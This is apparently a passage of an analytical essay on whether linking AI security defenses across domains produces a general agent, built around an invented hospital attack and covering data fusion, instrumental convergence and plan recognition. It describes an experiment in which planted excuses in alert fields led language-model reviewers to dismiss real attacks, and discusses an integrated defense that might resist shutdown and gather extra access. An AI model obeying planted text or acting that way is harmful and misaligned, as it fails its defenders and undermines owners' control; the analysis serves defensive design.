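# Whether integrating specialized defenses to close cross-domain gaps recreates a general agent

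## Specialized defenses, the gaps between them, and what counts as a general agent

Most organizations protect themselves with several separate security systems. One checks who is logging in, another watches network traffic, and others screen payments or run a building's alarms and air conditioning. Many of these systems now use artificial intelligence (AI). A specialized defense is an AI service, or a team using one, that protects a single domain and sees and acts only there. Attackers have no reason to stay inside one domain. Linking the defenses would help catch attacks that cross domains, but the linked system might become the kind of broad, goal-pursuing AI that people hoped to avoid by keeping each defense narrow.

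### An attack on a hospital

In an invented case, a caller rings a hospital's help desk, gives the name of a real employee, says that her phone is broken, and gets her password reset. He uses the new password to enter the hospital's network and looks around until he finds the finance system, where he changes a supplier's bank details so that the next payment will go to his own account. Then he opens the building controls and turns off the cooling in the room where the pharmacy stores its medicines.

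Four defenses stand in his way, and each of them registers something slightly odd.

| Defense | What it registers | Likely innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A password reset by phone, then a login from a new device | The employee has a new phone |
| Network | An account opening systems it seldom uses | She is covering for a colleague |
| Payments | New bank details for a known supplier | The supplier has changed banks |
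| Building | Cooling off in one storeroom | Someone is servicing the unit |

None of the four defenses has malfunctioned. The identity defense is right to let the login through, because a hospital that locked out every employee with a new phone would soon be short of staff. Some of the steps can be stopped individually. A clerk could discover the false bank details by calling the supplier on a number already on file, but every such change would then need a phone call, and the medicines would still be getting warm. The attack is recognizable because one account did all of this in one afternoon, but no single defense has the information in more than one row of the table.

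A cross-domain gap is an attack path whose steps are dangerous only in combination, so each specialized defense detects just a minor event in its own domain. Better detection within each domain narrows the gap a little, but closing it requires something that works across domains.

### General capability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) argued for picturing advanced AI as a collection of narrow systems, which he called "comprehensive AI services", rather than as one powerful mind with plans of its own. An AI service delivers a bounded result for a set task, using bounded resources and time. His standard example is machine translation, where the task ends once the system has translated the sentence it was given.

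In this model, general capability belongs to the pool of services as a whole rather than to any single service. When no existing service can handle a task, a development service builds one that can. Clients can order agents, meaning systems that plan and act in the world, for particular jobs, but the pool does not need an agent at its center. Drexler acknowledges that danger remains, because the same services could build a risky, self-modifying agent for anyone who asked. He concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

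Drexler also pictures all possible tasks as a space, with each service as a tile covering part of it. The gaps between tiles are services that nobody has developed yet. On this view, the hospital could fill its gap with one more tile, a service that coordinates the other four. Drexler thinks such coordinators are normal and can work with fairly little knowledge of what they coordinate, just as the manager of a chemical plant needs only a small part of what its chemists and accountants know. This seems right for spotting the attack, since a coordinator can detect that a reset, a change of bank details and a cooling switch all trace back to one account without understanding refrigeration. It is less convincing for stopping the attack, because anyone cutting off an account should first know whether a nurse is using it to look up doses.

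In section 32 of the report, Drexler applies the model to security on the largest scale. He asks what could keep a world stable if it contained superintelligent agents with no regard for human values, and proposes a set of security services that are in place before the threat and have far more resources than any attacker. AI systems would first play attackers and defenders in simulations that favored the attackers, until designers knew what it took to block an attack by a wide margin. The resulting defenses would go into service early. Surveillance would then provide a continually updated upper estimate of the physical harm each untrusted actor could do, and protective measures would prevent that harm.

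Drexler contrasts security services with the more familiar idea of one well-meaning AI agent that takes control of the world and optimizes it. He sees little hope for that idea because people would not agree on the agent's values or trust it with the job, and powerful states would probably act to stop it. He says security services avoid these problems because designing and running them need not amount to utility maximization by a single agent, in which one system ranks all possible outcomes on a single scale and always acts to get the highest expected score.

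Drexler calls the section an abstract sketch, and it doesn't explain how surveillance connects to protective measures, which is the part that matters most for the hospital. The section also fits poorly with his own definition of a service, because the surveillance is "ongoing" and the resources he is willing to contemplate are "literally astronomical". A budget that large is still a bound if somebody has fixed the figure and the system has to keep to it, but otherwise the system is a service in name only.

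### Three properties

A general agent is a single system that has broad knowledge and broad powers to act, and that pursues an open-ended goal. An open-ended goal is one with no set point of completion and no fixed limit on time, resources or means. A system can have broad knowledge, broad powers or an open-ended goal without having the other two.

*Breadth of knowledge* is how many domains the system can make sense of. A good translation system needs a lot of it, since the next text may be about cricket or kidney disease, but the system still only translates. Drexler concludes that a narrow task does not call for narrow knowledge. He wrote in 2019 that for AI systems "Generality is a challenge, not a default." Large language models have since made generality the default, and a security firm that builds a product on one gets broad knowledge even if it doesn't want it. Breadth of knowledge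 alone is therefore now weak evidence of whether a system is a general agent.

*Breadth of action* is how many domains the system can change. An emergency script that shuts down every machine in a hospital in a fixed order has great breadth of action, though it contains almost no knowledge.

*Openness of goal* is about whether the system has any signal that it has finished or used enough resources. The thermostat in the medicine store runs for years and never completes its task, but its goal is not open-ended because all it can do is switch a compressor on and off. A goal with a finite target can still be open-ended. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before,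 but if checking uses up nothing the agent values, it has no reason to stop.

Many security goals have no clear end point, even when they sound finite. An administrator trying to get an intruder out of a network, for example, can always look in one more place, so any limit on time or effort has to come from outside the goal.

Drexler describes a system with all three properties when he warns about reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Suppose someone gave a system trained this way full access to the internet, including other AI services, and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet that a share price will fall, then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Like the hospital's attacker, it would cross domains because nothing in its goal confines it to one.

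*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses a similar test. It names intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness as the pillars of agency, and holds that dangerous agency requires all three. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts, and is designed to have no goal-directedness and few affordances. Ruling out all goals is stricter than ruling out only open-ended ones. A chess program would fail the stricter standard because it aims at checkmate, but it would pass the looser one because its goal ends with the game. The looser standard is the useful one for defenses, because a system with no goal could describe the attack on the hospital and do nothing about it.

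### Why the openness of the goal matters most

Convergent instrumental goals are aims, such as self-preservation and gaining resources, that help with almost any open-ended goal. The idea goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted", even if their goals looked harmless. Bostrom generalized this into a thesis with five such goals: preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and gaining resources.

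Bostrom's argument for self-preservation depends on an agent having a goal that extends into the future. If the agent is still running then, it can act to make success more likely, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own existence. A translation system whose task ends with the current sentence has no such goal and gains nothing by running afterward. Drexler concludes more generally that Bostrom's thesis applies to a wide range of goals, but only to those of indefinite scope and duration. Gathering power wastes time on a bounded task, and developers can train a system not to do it.

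Keeping to a narrow subject offers no such protection. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarking around 1990 that the goal of playing the best possible chess could justify converting all available resources into chess-playing machinery. The reason to seek more resources comes from the goal, but knowledge and powers of action still matter a good deal, since they determine whether a system can work out that more resources would help and whether it can get them.

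If the hospital's integrated defense had the standing goal of minimizing harm from attackers, with no limit attached, it would have a reason to delay being switched off for maintenance, because an attack might come in that hour. It would also have a reason to hold administrator rights on more machines and collect more data about the staff. This behavior would be hard to catch because it looks like diligent security work. Some self-protection is also legitimate, since a defense would be useless if an intruder could simply disable it. Drexler's treatment of integrity suggests that legitimate self-protection may differ in leaving the owners in control. Ordinary security services protect software from tampering while still letting its owners upgrade or replace it.

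How strongly any of this predicts behavior is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue power. Thorstad says he could use more money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system may likewise have several goals that constrain one another. The further claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity needs much more support, which he thinks the leading arguments do not provide.

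Tarsney (2025) takes an intermediate position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Using a formal decision-theoretic framework, he finds at least "an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But the claim may have limited predictive use, because one often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's ultimate goals. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

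A hospital's defense has no such chance. For systems on that scale, an open-ended goal is better treated as a warning sign than as a forecast. But the objections are strongest against the catastrophic version of the claim, and a hospital would still have a problem if its defense kept a few more passwords than it needs without anyone noticing.

### The dilemma

If the hospital keeps its four defenses separate, the caller's attack succeeds. If it joins them, the combined system needs some knowledge of all four domains. To stop an attack already under way, it must also be able to act in several of them, for example by locking the account, holding the payment, and restarting the cooling. So the system needs both broad knowledge and broad powers to act. The remaining property of a general agent, an open-ended goal, seems to follow from the task, because keeping the hospital safe is never finished.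 In closing the gap, the hospital appears to have built a general agent.

There is also outside pressure toward autonomous agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, acknowledges that high capability can in theory exist without agency, but predicts that the most impactful systems will be fully autonomous agents.

The dilemma's weak point is its assumption that some piece of software must pursue the goal "keep the hospital safe." The hospital has that goal, but a coordinator could have a narrower task, such as examining one account for one hour with a short list of permitted actions. People disagree about whether a long series of such tasks adds up to an open-ended goal anyway, and about Drexler's expectation that humans will keep the strategic choices for themselves.

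"Joining" is also too coarse a word, because it covers four jobs that may have different requirements. Fusing information means combining the four defenses' reports into a shared, updated estimate of what is happening across domains, without selecting a response. Inferring intent means estimating the attacker's goal and next steps from his actions so far, for instance whether he turned off the cooling to do damage or to keep the staff busy while the money moved. Choosing a joint response means deciding what to do in several domains together, such as holding the payment at once but leaving the account open a little longer to see where he goes. Authorizing that response means giving permission for it, either during the attack or beforehand, for conditions that people have specified.

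## Combining information across domains without choosing a response

At the hospital, fusion might combine the four minor reports to estimate an even chance that somebody has taken over a particular employee's account. The field of data fusion developed around military sensors in the 1980s, and ordinary companies now use similar methods in their security software.

### From four reports to one picture

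The system first collects the reports and converts them to a common format. The building controls may log "unit 3 off, 15:40" while the finance system logs "vendor 881 edited, 3:12 PM", and one of the clocks may be wrong. After conversion, each entry has a time, an event and some identifier for whoever caused it.

The defenses' identifiers rarely match. The identity defense has the employee's name, the network defense has a device address, the finance system has a user number, and the building controls may have only the terminal somebody used. Engineers call linking these identifiers to one account "association". It depends on routine records, such as an up-to-date list of who has which phone. The method in *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) groups alerts by username and network address.

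The system then weighs the linked reports together and publishes the result as an entry in a shared picture for the staff and all four defenses. A good entry gives the account, the estimated probability of an attack, the reports behind it and any remaining innocent explanation. Because every defense reads the same entry, a mistake in it reaches all of them.

### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule sets out how the weighing should go. Its simplest form uses odds:

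odds after a signal = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A signal's likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing it during an attack divided by the chance of seeing it when there is no attack. Suppose the odds that an intruder is using a given account today are 1 to 1,000,000, and that each of three signals (the phone reset with a new device, the unfamiliar systems, and the new bank details) appears in every attack of this kind but on only 1 in 100 innocent accounts a day. Each signal then has a likelihood ratio of 100. The reset raises the odds to 1 to 10,000, which would hardly justify a phone call. The unfamiliar systems raise them to 1 to 100, and the bank details raise them to 1 to 1.

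Multiplying like this is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that once you know whether there is an attack, one signal gives you no further information about the others. If the network defense raised its alert only because it didn't recognize the new phone, the alert adds nothing to what the identity defense already reported, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the final odds are 1 to 100 instead of even.

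Partial overlap between signals is harder to spot. An employee who has just moved to the finance office may get a new phone and start opening unfamiliar systems in the same week. If 1 in 5 innocent accounts with a new phone also opens unfamiliar systems, the second signal multiplies the odds by only 5. Even if the bank details still count in full, the final odds are 1 to 20.

Security teams seldom know these ratios, so their software uses cruder scores. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested several of them in a simulated company. One common formula updates an account's risk *r* when a signal of weight *w* arrives:

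new *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

Two signals of weight 0.5 therefore give a risk of 0.75. In the simulation, this formula produced 290 false alarms a day. Heavily discounting signals from rules that fired frequently cut false alarms to 30 a day, and the system still detected the same share of attacks. The discount works roughly like a likelihood ratio, since a rule that often fires on innocent accounts is weak evidence.

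Counting the different types of alert, instead of every alert, is also a crude guard against repeats. A rule that goes off a thousand times because of one broken printer then counts only once, but two rules with different names that respond to the same fact still count twice. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) compared simple ways of ranking alerts, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 means every real attack alert ranks above every false one. Over a one-hour window, counting types scored 0.87 and counting all alerts scored 0.72.

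### What tests have found

Canale's simulated company had 200 employees, 35 sources of log data and 26 types of attack. He judged each method by the share of attacks it found while raising at most ten false alarms a day, because analysts' attention runs out long before computing capacity does. Rules applied to each event separately caught 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, and when limited to ten false alarms a day they caught no attacks.

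One of his experiments comes close to measuring the cross-domain gap. He kept the attacks and signals the same and changed only whether suspicion about one account or device could spread to others linked to it. Spreading suspicion raised the share of attacks found from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed between layers of the company's systems, but only from 63% to 66% for attacks that stayed in one layer. Most of the benefit therefore came from spreading suspicion across layers.

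These are best-case figures. The simulation had nearly complete records, far more attacks than a real company would see, and no domain as remote from computing as a storeroom's cooling. When Canale tested attack types written after he had tuned the rules, the linked system's detection rate fell from 97% to 30%. He also tested real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of testers had played the attackers. Only one alert within the budget detected the team's activity, but the records came from a single source, so there was little to link.

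Uetz and colleagues used eight sets of alerts, and their best combination of scores averaged 0.92 on data it had not been fitted to. In one set, the top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of the 44 real attack alerts, whereas ranking by severity would have put about 29 there. That tenth still contained more than 900 alerts, so analysts would have had to read some 875 false ones over about four days. Only one of the eight sets recorded the activity of real users. Each set came from a single detection product, so the study is better evidence about weighing alerts than about combining information across domains. The method also used alerts from before and after the one it was ranking, so it had to wait for the later ones. When it could use only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75.

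Results are much worse when the identifying details are missing. *CT0* (2026) used an archive of 2.66 million alerts from simulated company networks, and gave its models only the type of each alert and a rough count, with no addresses or times. When about a quarter of the alert groups could be reviewed, one model found 6.0% of the groups labeled as attacks, while random selection should have found about a quarter of them. The missing details may not be the whole explanation, but a system can't link alerts without data showing whose they are.

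*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers at 208 organizations graded 1,088 alerts from the deployed product and judged 80.1% of them correct. That is a respectable rate outside a laboratory, but it covers only the alerts that were raised and doesn't measure how many attacks the product missed.

Some attacks go undetected because nobody recorded the relevant step. Silva, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Alert Correlation*, staged an attack that began with a fake email carrying a malicious program. None of their detectors detected the email. The program's hidden connection to the attacker set off one of the three network detectors, and a later network scan set off all three, so the scan was rated at the highest severity. Fusion could link the later steps to each other but not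 to the email. Because all three detectors monitored the same traffic, their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent signals would have been.

### Wrong links and planted reports

Association can fail by counting one person as two. When Canale removed the list connecting devices to their owners, the system treated an employee's laptop and account as separate suspects, each with half the evidence, and false alarms rose by 64%.

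It can also treat several people as one person, a particular danger in a hospital where 30 nurses may share a terminal. If each signal appears on 1 in 100 innocent accounts a day, the chance that at least one of the 30 nurses produces it is about 26%. At the terminal, the signal's likelihood ratio is therefore less than 4 instead of 100. Three such signals should multiply the odds by about 57, but a system that mistook the terminal for a single person would multiply them by a million. Canale reduced this problem by stopping suspicion from spreading through anything with more than 150 connections, but the nurses' terminal would have too few connections for this limit to apply.

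Attackers can write some of the evidence. In another of Canale's experiments, an automated attacker put text into fields it controlled, such as a file path or the stated reason for a request. It then checked whether a language model reviewing the alerts had dismissed the case, and tried again if not. Excluding cases the models dismissed without the added text, the attacker got a small model to dismiss 56% within eight tries. It got a stronger model to dismiss 17% on the first try, and the rate was still 17% after four. Direct orders to ignore the alert rarely worked, but plausible excuses did, such as a claim that the engineering team had authorized an urgent repair. The hospital's caller could do the same by entering a realistic service ticket number when he turns off the cooling.

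Drawing on several domains gives some protection against this, because the attacker has to falsify more than one record. When Canale ran the attacker against his complete system, it failed to hide any of the seven attacks it tried to cover up, since each had left another alert it couldn't edit. Seven attacks is a small sample, but the mechanism makes sense.

Uetz and colleagues point out that a patient attacker can also leave gaps between steps that are longer than the period over which the system adds up evidence. The obvious answer is to keep evidence for longer, but in Canale's simulation, where suspicion faded by half over a set time, lengthening that time from one hour to 24 raised false alarms from about 10 to 120 a day.

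### Where description ends

The usual vocabulary for fusion comes from a late-1980s model by the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US government committee that oversaw defense research. The model divides fusion into levels. The table follows the version in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, 2004) and uses examples from the hospital.

| JDL level | What it covers | At the hospital |
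|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signals and their features | A login record, a temperature reading |
| 1 | Individual people and objects | Someone is using this account from a new phone |
| 2 | Relationships | The account that changed the bank details also turned off the cooling |
| 3 | Impact | The medicines will be too warm by evening |
| 4 | Planning and control of the process | Turn on detailed logging in the finance system |

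Levels 0 to 3 cover estimation, and Level 4 covers decisions. Llinas and colleagues crossed Level 4 out of their table because they regarded it as part of managing resources. *Data fusion information group (DFIG) model meets AI+ML* (Blasch, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) keeps Level 4 in its model but makes the same distinction, with machine learning for "awareness" at levels 1 to 3 and reinforcement learning "for control" at Level 4.

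Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on pilots, described the same process in people. Her three levels of situation awareness are perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A guard at the hospital might see that the cooling is off, realize that the same account changed a supplier's bank details, and expect the medicines to spoil. Deciding and acting are separate, later stages in Endsley's model, so the three levels only describe the situation.

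The top descriptive level in both models is the most likely to turn into advice, because impact depends on what the hospital values and a forecast depends on what it does. "The medicines will spoil by eight unless someone restarts the cooling" is still a forecast, but it leaves the reader little to decide. A system that produced such a forecast for every possible response would do most of what a planner does. Forecasting the attacker's next move often also requires estimating what he wants, which is a separate task.

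### Whether accuracy is enough of a goal

Levels 0 to 3 seem to need no goal beyond getting the estimate right. Section 21 of Drexler's report supports this view. He argues there that a narrow task can draw on broad knowledge, and he describes a translation system as a function that takes in one string of text and returns another. He expects developers to let subjects such as chemistry and history overlap inside the system, because training for the task is enough to keep it focused. He cites a Google translation system that gave sentences with the same meaning similar internal representations, whichever language they came from. A shared picture similarly represents a login record and a thermostat log as parts of one event.

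In this model, a fusion service maps reports to an estimate, and it can use knowledge of both refrigeration and banking without having goals in either domain. Drexler leaves open how many tasks are like translation, and fusion differs from translation in two important ways.

Unlike translating a sentence, monitoring a hospital has no natural end. The usual remedy is to divide the work into updates, each of which produces an estimate from the reports received so far. But even a single update may not end. Llinas and colleagues describe how the levels can keep revising one another's conclusions in "potentially-endless" cycles, and say that a "stopping criterion" is necessary. Bostrom's paperclip counter has the same problem, and a limit on the number of passes solves it.

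The other difference is that translating a text leaves the original unchanged, whereas a shared picture affects what the staff do, and so affects the next batch of reports. This is harmless if developers train the system to make the best estimate from the reports it has been given. If they instead reward it for being accurate over the coming year, it would score better in a more predictable hospital, such as one that had turned off most remote access. Both goals could be called "accuracy", but only the first is bounded. None of the tests above covered behavior that the second goal might encourage, so for now this is an argument about design rather than a finding.

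### Thresholds, rankings and sensors

Even a system that makes accurate estimates needs a rule for when to report them to someone. In Canale's scheme for training a model to review alerts, the scoring determines that rule. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing a real attack. It earned half a point for sending a real attack to a person and nothing for sending a false alarm. If the probability of an attack is *p*, closing the alert earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it on earns 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher on average whenever *p* is below 0.4.

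Under those payoffs, the model would send the hospital's case to a person if the odds of an attack were even, but close it if they were 1 to 100. A hospital that considered a missed attack 1,000 times as bad as a wasted check would want a person to check any case with odds above 1 to 1,000. The same evidence can therefore lead to different decisions, depending on how bad a missed attack is judged to be relative to a wasted check. Somebody has to make that judgment, but once made, it is a fixed number and involves no open-ended goal. If the identity defense automatically locks every account whose estimate passes 0.5, however, whoever set that threshold has chosen a response, and the fusion system triggers it each time an estimate passes the threshold.

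Ranking has a similar effect on people. If analysts in Canale's simulation had read only the ten highest-ranked case files each day, they would have found 46% of the attacks if the ranking system spread suspicion between linked accounts and devices, and 21% if it didn't. The order also depends on values, since sorting by probability alone would put near-certain misuse of a printer above an even chance of spoiled medicines. Training matters too, because a system rewarded whenever analysts acted on its alerts could learn to make them sound alarming. Drexler warns that advice optimized to produce results will also be optimized to get itself accepted, and he would avoid this by optimizing for how well the advice would work if someone took it. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he pairs AI that discovers patterns with governance of what it flags and reports. As a modest step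 in that direction, Uetz and colleagues suggest displaying the separate scores behind each ranking so that analysts can see why an alert is near the top. Hiding low-ranked alerts altogether would control what reviewers know more than ranking them does.

A fusion system begins to act when it directs the sensors. With the odds at 1 to 100, the system could settle the matter by having someone call the supplier, turning on a camera in the storeroom, or reading the employee's messages. Statisticians would choose among these by the value of the information, which is how much the answer is likely to improve the hospital's decision, minus the burden of getting it. If accuracy is the only goal and looking imposes no burden, the system always has a reason to look further and seek access to more places. This is a small version of the convergent goal of gaining resources, and it can arise before the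 system has chosen any response to the attacker.

In one of Canale's comparisons, tools for investigating alerts helped a language model preserve 47% of the attacks, up from 30% without them. With the tools, the model also let through 18.7 false alarms a day instead of 2.7, so part of the improvement may reflect a greater reluctance to close cases.

But the system doesn't always need to choose where to look. Canale also compared ways of spotting new connections between software services. A brief count of every call found all 23 new connections, while detailed sampling aimed at unusual activity found 20. The hospital could likewise keep short, fixed records of everything and let the system request a few checks per case from a list. Calling the supplier could be on that list, while reading an employee's messages would need a person's approval each time.

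## Inferring what an attacker is trying to do

A shared picture can show that the same account changed the bank details and turned off the cooling. What the staff should do next depends on whether the caller is after the money or the medicines. Working that out is called intent inference, and computer scientists have long studied it as "plan recognition".

### Planning in reverse

A planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Plan recognition starts with part of the sequence and infers the goal. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) describes this as planning in reverse and shows that an unmodified planner can do it.

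They begin with Bayes' rule. If *O* is the sequence of observed actions and *G* is a possible goal, then

P(G given O) is proportional to P(O given G) × P(G)

P(G) is the prior, the probability of the goal before any actions are observed. The difficult term is P(O given G), the chance that somebody with that goal would act this way. Ramírez and Geffner calculate it from plan costs. For each goal, the planner finds the lowest-cost plan that contains all the observed actions in order, and the lowest-cost plan that does not. Δ is the first plan's cost minus the second's. It is negative when the plan containing the observed actions costs less, and positive when it costs more.

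The method assumes that people prefer cheap plans, with a plan's probability falling exponentially as its cost rises. The odds that someone with goal *G* would produce these actions are then exp(−βΔ). Because the chances of producing them and of not producing them must add up to 1,

P(O given G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

The constant β sets how strongly the attacker is assumed to prefer efficient plans. If β is 0, every goal has a likelihood of one half, so the observations don't help identify the attacker's goal. A large β describes an attacker who rarely takes an unnecessary step.

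Suppose the hospital's caller has reset the password, entered the network and opened the finance system, but has not yet changed anything. Each step counts as 1, β is 1, and we consider only two goals, theft and sabotage of the medicines, with equal priors. A thief needs one more step, for a total of four, and his shortest alternative, perhaps a scheme with forged invoices, takes seven. A saboteur needs five steps in total because he visited the finance system, whereas going straight to the building controls would have taken four.

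| Goal | Cheapest plan with the observed steps | Cheapest plan without them | Δ | Likelihood | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 4 | 7 | −3 | 0.95 | 78% |
| Sabotage | 5 | 4 | +1 | 0.27 | 22% |

The last column is each likelihood divided by the sum of the two. If sabotage had been four times as common as theft in past attacks, the same evidence would put the probability of theft at 47%.

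Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on a simulated hacker with about 15 possible goals, which were combinations of breaking into, vandalizing and stealing from servers. When the program received a tenth of the hacker's actions, or roughly two steps out of 18, it always rated the real goal as most likely, but on average 1.8 goals tied for that rating. With half of the actions, it always singled out the right goal. The fastest planner they used took four to six seconds per case.

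Those hackers' goals were unusually easy to infer because each hacker followed an optimal plan. The method also assumes that every action has a predictable effect and that both sides know the starting situation. The hospital's caller has to search because he doesn't know where the finance system is, and his searching would count as a detour under the formula. Researchers have since extended the approach to agents with partial knowledge, according to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the field.

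### When the real goal is not on the list

The formula ranks only the goals on its list. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021) explicitly defines the correct answer as a member of that list. If the caller wants patient records and nobody listed that goal, its prior is zero. Multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero, so no amount of evidence can raise the goal's probability, and the probabilities of theft and sabotage will still add up to 100%.

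The problem appears in the hospital example if the caller now changes the bank details, opens the building controls and turns off the cooling. Theft and sabotage each have a Δ of +2, because either goal alone would have taken four steps instead of six. Both likelihoods fall to 0.12, yet the program reports a 50% chance of each, just as it would if both goals explained the evidence well. Adding "theft and sabotage together" as a third goal with an equal prior changes the result. The same six steps in a different order would have achieved the combined goal equally well, so its Δ is 0, its likelihood is 0.5, and its probability is 68%.

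Even that answer could be wrong. If the caller turned off the cooling to keep the staff busy, theft is his only goal. But a model in which every action has a guaranteed effect cannot represent a step that only improves his chances, so it counts the diversion as wasted effort.

A partial remedy is to add an entry for "something else" with a fixed likelihood. With a prior of 10% and a likelihood of 0.5, this entry would rise to 32% after the six steps if theft and sabotage were the only other goals. The staff could then see that their list fits badly, but the entry wouldn't help them predict what the caller will do next. The list also needs innocent goals, such as covering for a colleague in accounts, because without them the program will interpret every employee's behavior as some kind of crime.

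Better software doesn't remove the difficulty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* discusses the same problem for a system that generates its own explanations, and concedes that the system can never be sure it has found all the good ones without checking every possibility. The paper suggests including at least every theory that people have already proposed. For a hospital, that would mean listing every motive known from earlier attacks.

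### Attackers who disguise their goals

An attacker can exploit the preference for short plans. In the worked example, a saboteur adds only one step by opening the finance system on his way to the building controls, and the program then assigns a 78% probability to his being a thief.

Research on cooperative robots shows how an attacker might choose such steps systematically. Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* describes a robot that picks the plan that best distinguishes its goal from the alternatives, so that a human teammate can tell what it is doing. To do this, the robot must estimate how the teammate will interpret each action. An attacker who could estimate how the hospital's software will interpret each action could pick the plan that points most strongly to the wrong goal.

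The defenders can respond by listing "sabotage disguised as theft" as a goal, with plans that include the misleading steps. The attacker may anticipate that too, and the guessing could continue indefinitely. But some steps are unavoidable. The caller can visit other systems to mislead the defenders, but he can't spoil the medicines without letting them get warm, so a temperature alarm in the storeroom works whatever the defenders believe about his motives.

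Attackers who behave erratically are harder to predict, even when they aren't trying to deceive. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) trained software to predict a simulated intruder's next action. The software predicted best when the intruder headed straight for its target, and did worse when the intruder wandered or switched between strategies. In every case, it was better at predicting which part of the network the intruder would act on than which machine. Even a coarse prediction is useful, since staff can use it to decide where to look.

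### How well language models predict attackers

Large language models (LLMs) don't need a hand-written list of goals and actions, because they were trained on many descriptions of attacks. Most tests of LLMs on this task use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' behavior. It distinguishes tactics, which are the purposes of individual steps, such as getting in or stealing data, from techniques, which are the ways of achieving them.

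Models are fairly good at identifying the technique an attacker has just used. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) gave them low-level records of a computer's activity and asked for five candidate techniques. Claude Sonnet 5 included the correct one 91% of the time. The rate was about 67% for the best model that an organization could run on its own machines, as a hospital would have to do if it couldn't send its records to an outside company.

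Identifying which stage of an attack the evidence comes from appears to be harder. *SecLog-Bench* (2026) gave models evidence from several kinds of log and asked them to choose among four labels, one of which meant insufficient evidence. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 44% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The models had more trouble distinguishing the stages from one another and from insufficient evidence than detecting that there was an attack. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 91%, because a model that offers five candidates has more chances to be right than a model that offers one.

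*AttackSeqBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a model can predict an attacker's steps. An LLM wrote its questions from 408 published reports of real attacks. A question might describe some of an attacker's steps and ask which of four tactics belonged at a certain point in the sequence. In one version of the test, the model being tested also received a summary of the attack with the relevant passage removed.

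| Question | Best model | Three security experts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tactic? | 65% | 51% | 25% |
| Which technique? | 73% | 71% | 25% |
| Is this step plausible here? (yes or no) | 72% | 64% | 50% |

The experts answered only 35 questions of each kind, so the models' lead over them is uncertain. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones would probably score higher. Models trained to reason at length generally did no better than ordinary ones. In one example, a reasoning model began by misreading the order of events, questioned its reading, and still gave the wrong answer.

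Some of the yes-or-no questions described a sequence that the report contradicted. Given the rest of the summary, GPT-4o correctly answered yes for 96% of the true sequences but no for only 27% of the false ones, far worse than chance. This weakness would matter a great deal to a security team, because an analyst who asked such a model whether the caller was about to attack the pharmacy would probably get a yes either way.

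The test is also easier than forecasting, because the model infers a missing step from a summary that can include what happened afterward. Defenders don't have that information during an attack.

*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) found that its model identified tactics more accurately the more often they had appeared in the training data. A model that relies on past examples will be weakest against an attacker who does something new.

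### Predicting an agent without being one

None of the methods so far needs a goal of its own in the sense that matters here. Ramírez and Geffner's program runs the planner twice for each listed goal, compares the costs and stops. It represents the goal of stealing money but has no tendency to pursue it, just as a detective can work out a burglar's plan without wanting to steal anything.

The "Scientist AI" proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues builds on this distinction. The system would predict what agents do, including how they plan and deceive, without choosing its predictions for the effects those predictions would have. The latest version, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), has two main ingredients, one concerning the data and the other the training.

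The data keep claims separate from facts. If a log contains the words "urgent repair authorized", the system records that somebody wrote them and assigns a separate probability to whether anyone authorized a repair. This is meant to stop the system from imitating what people say, and it would also be a sensible way to treat text that an intruder may have written. The paper specifies what converting data into this form must achieve but does not yet give a finished algorithm for it.

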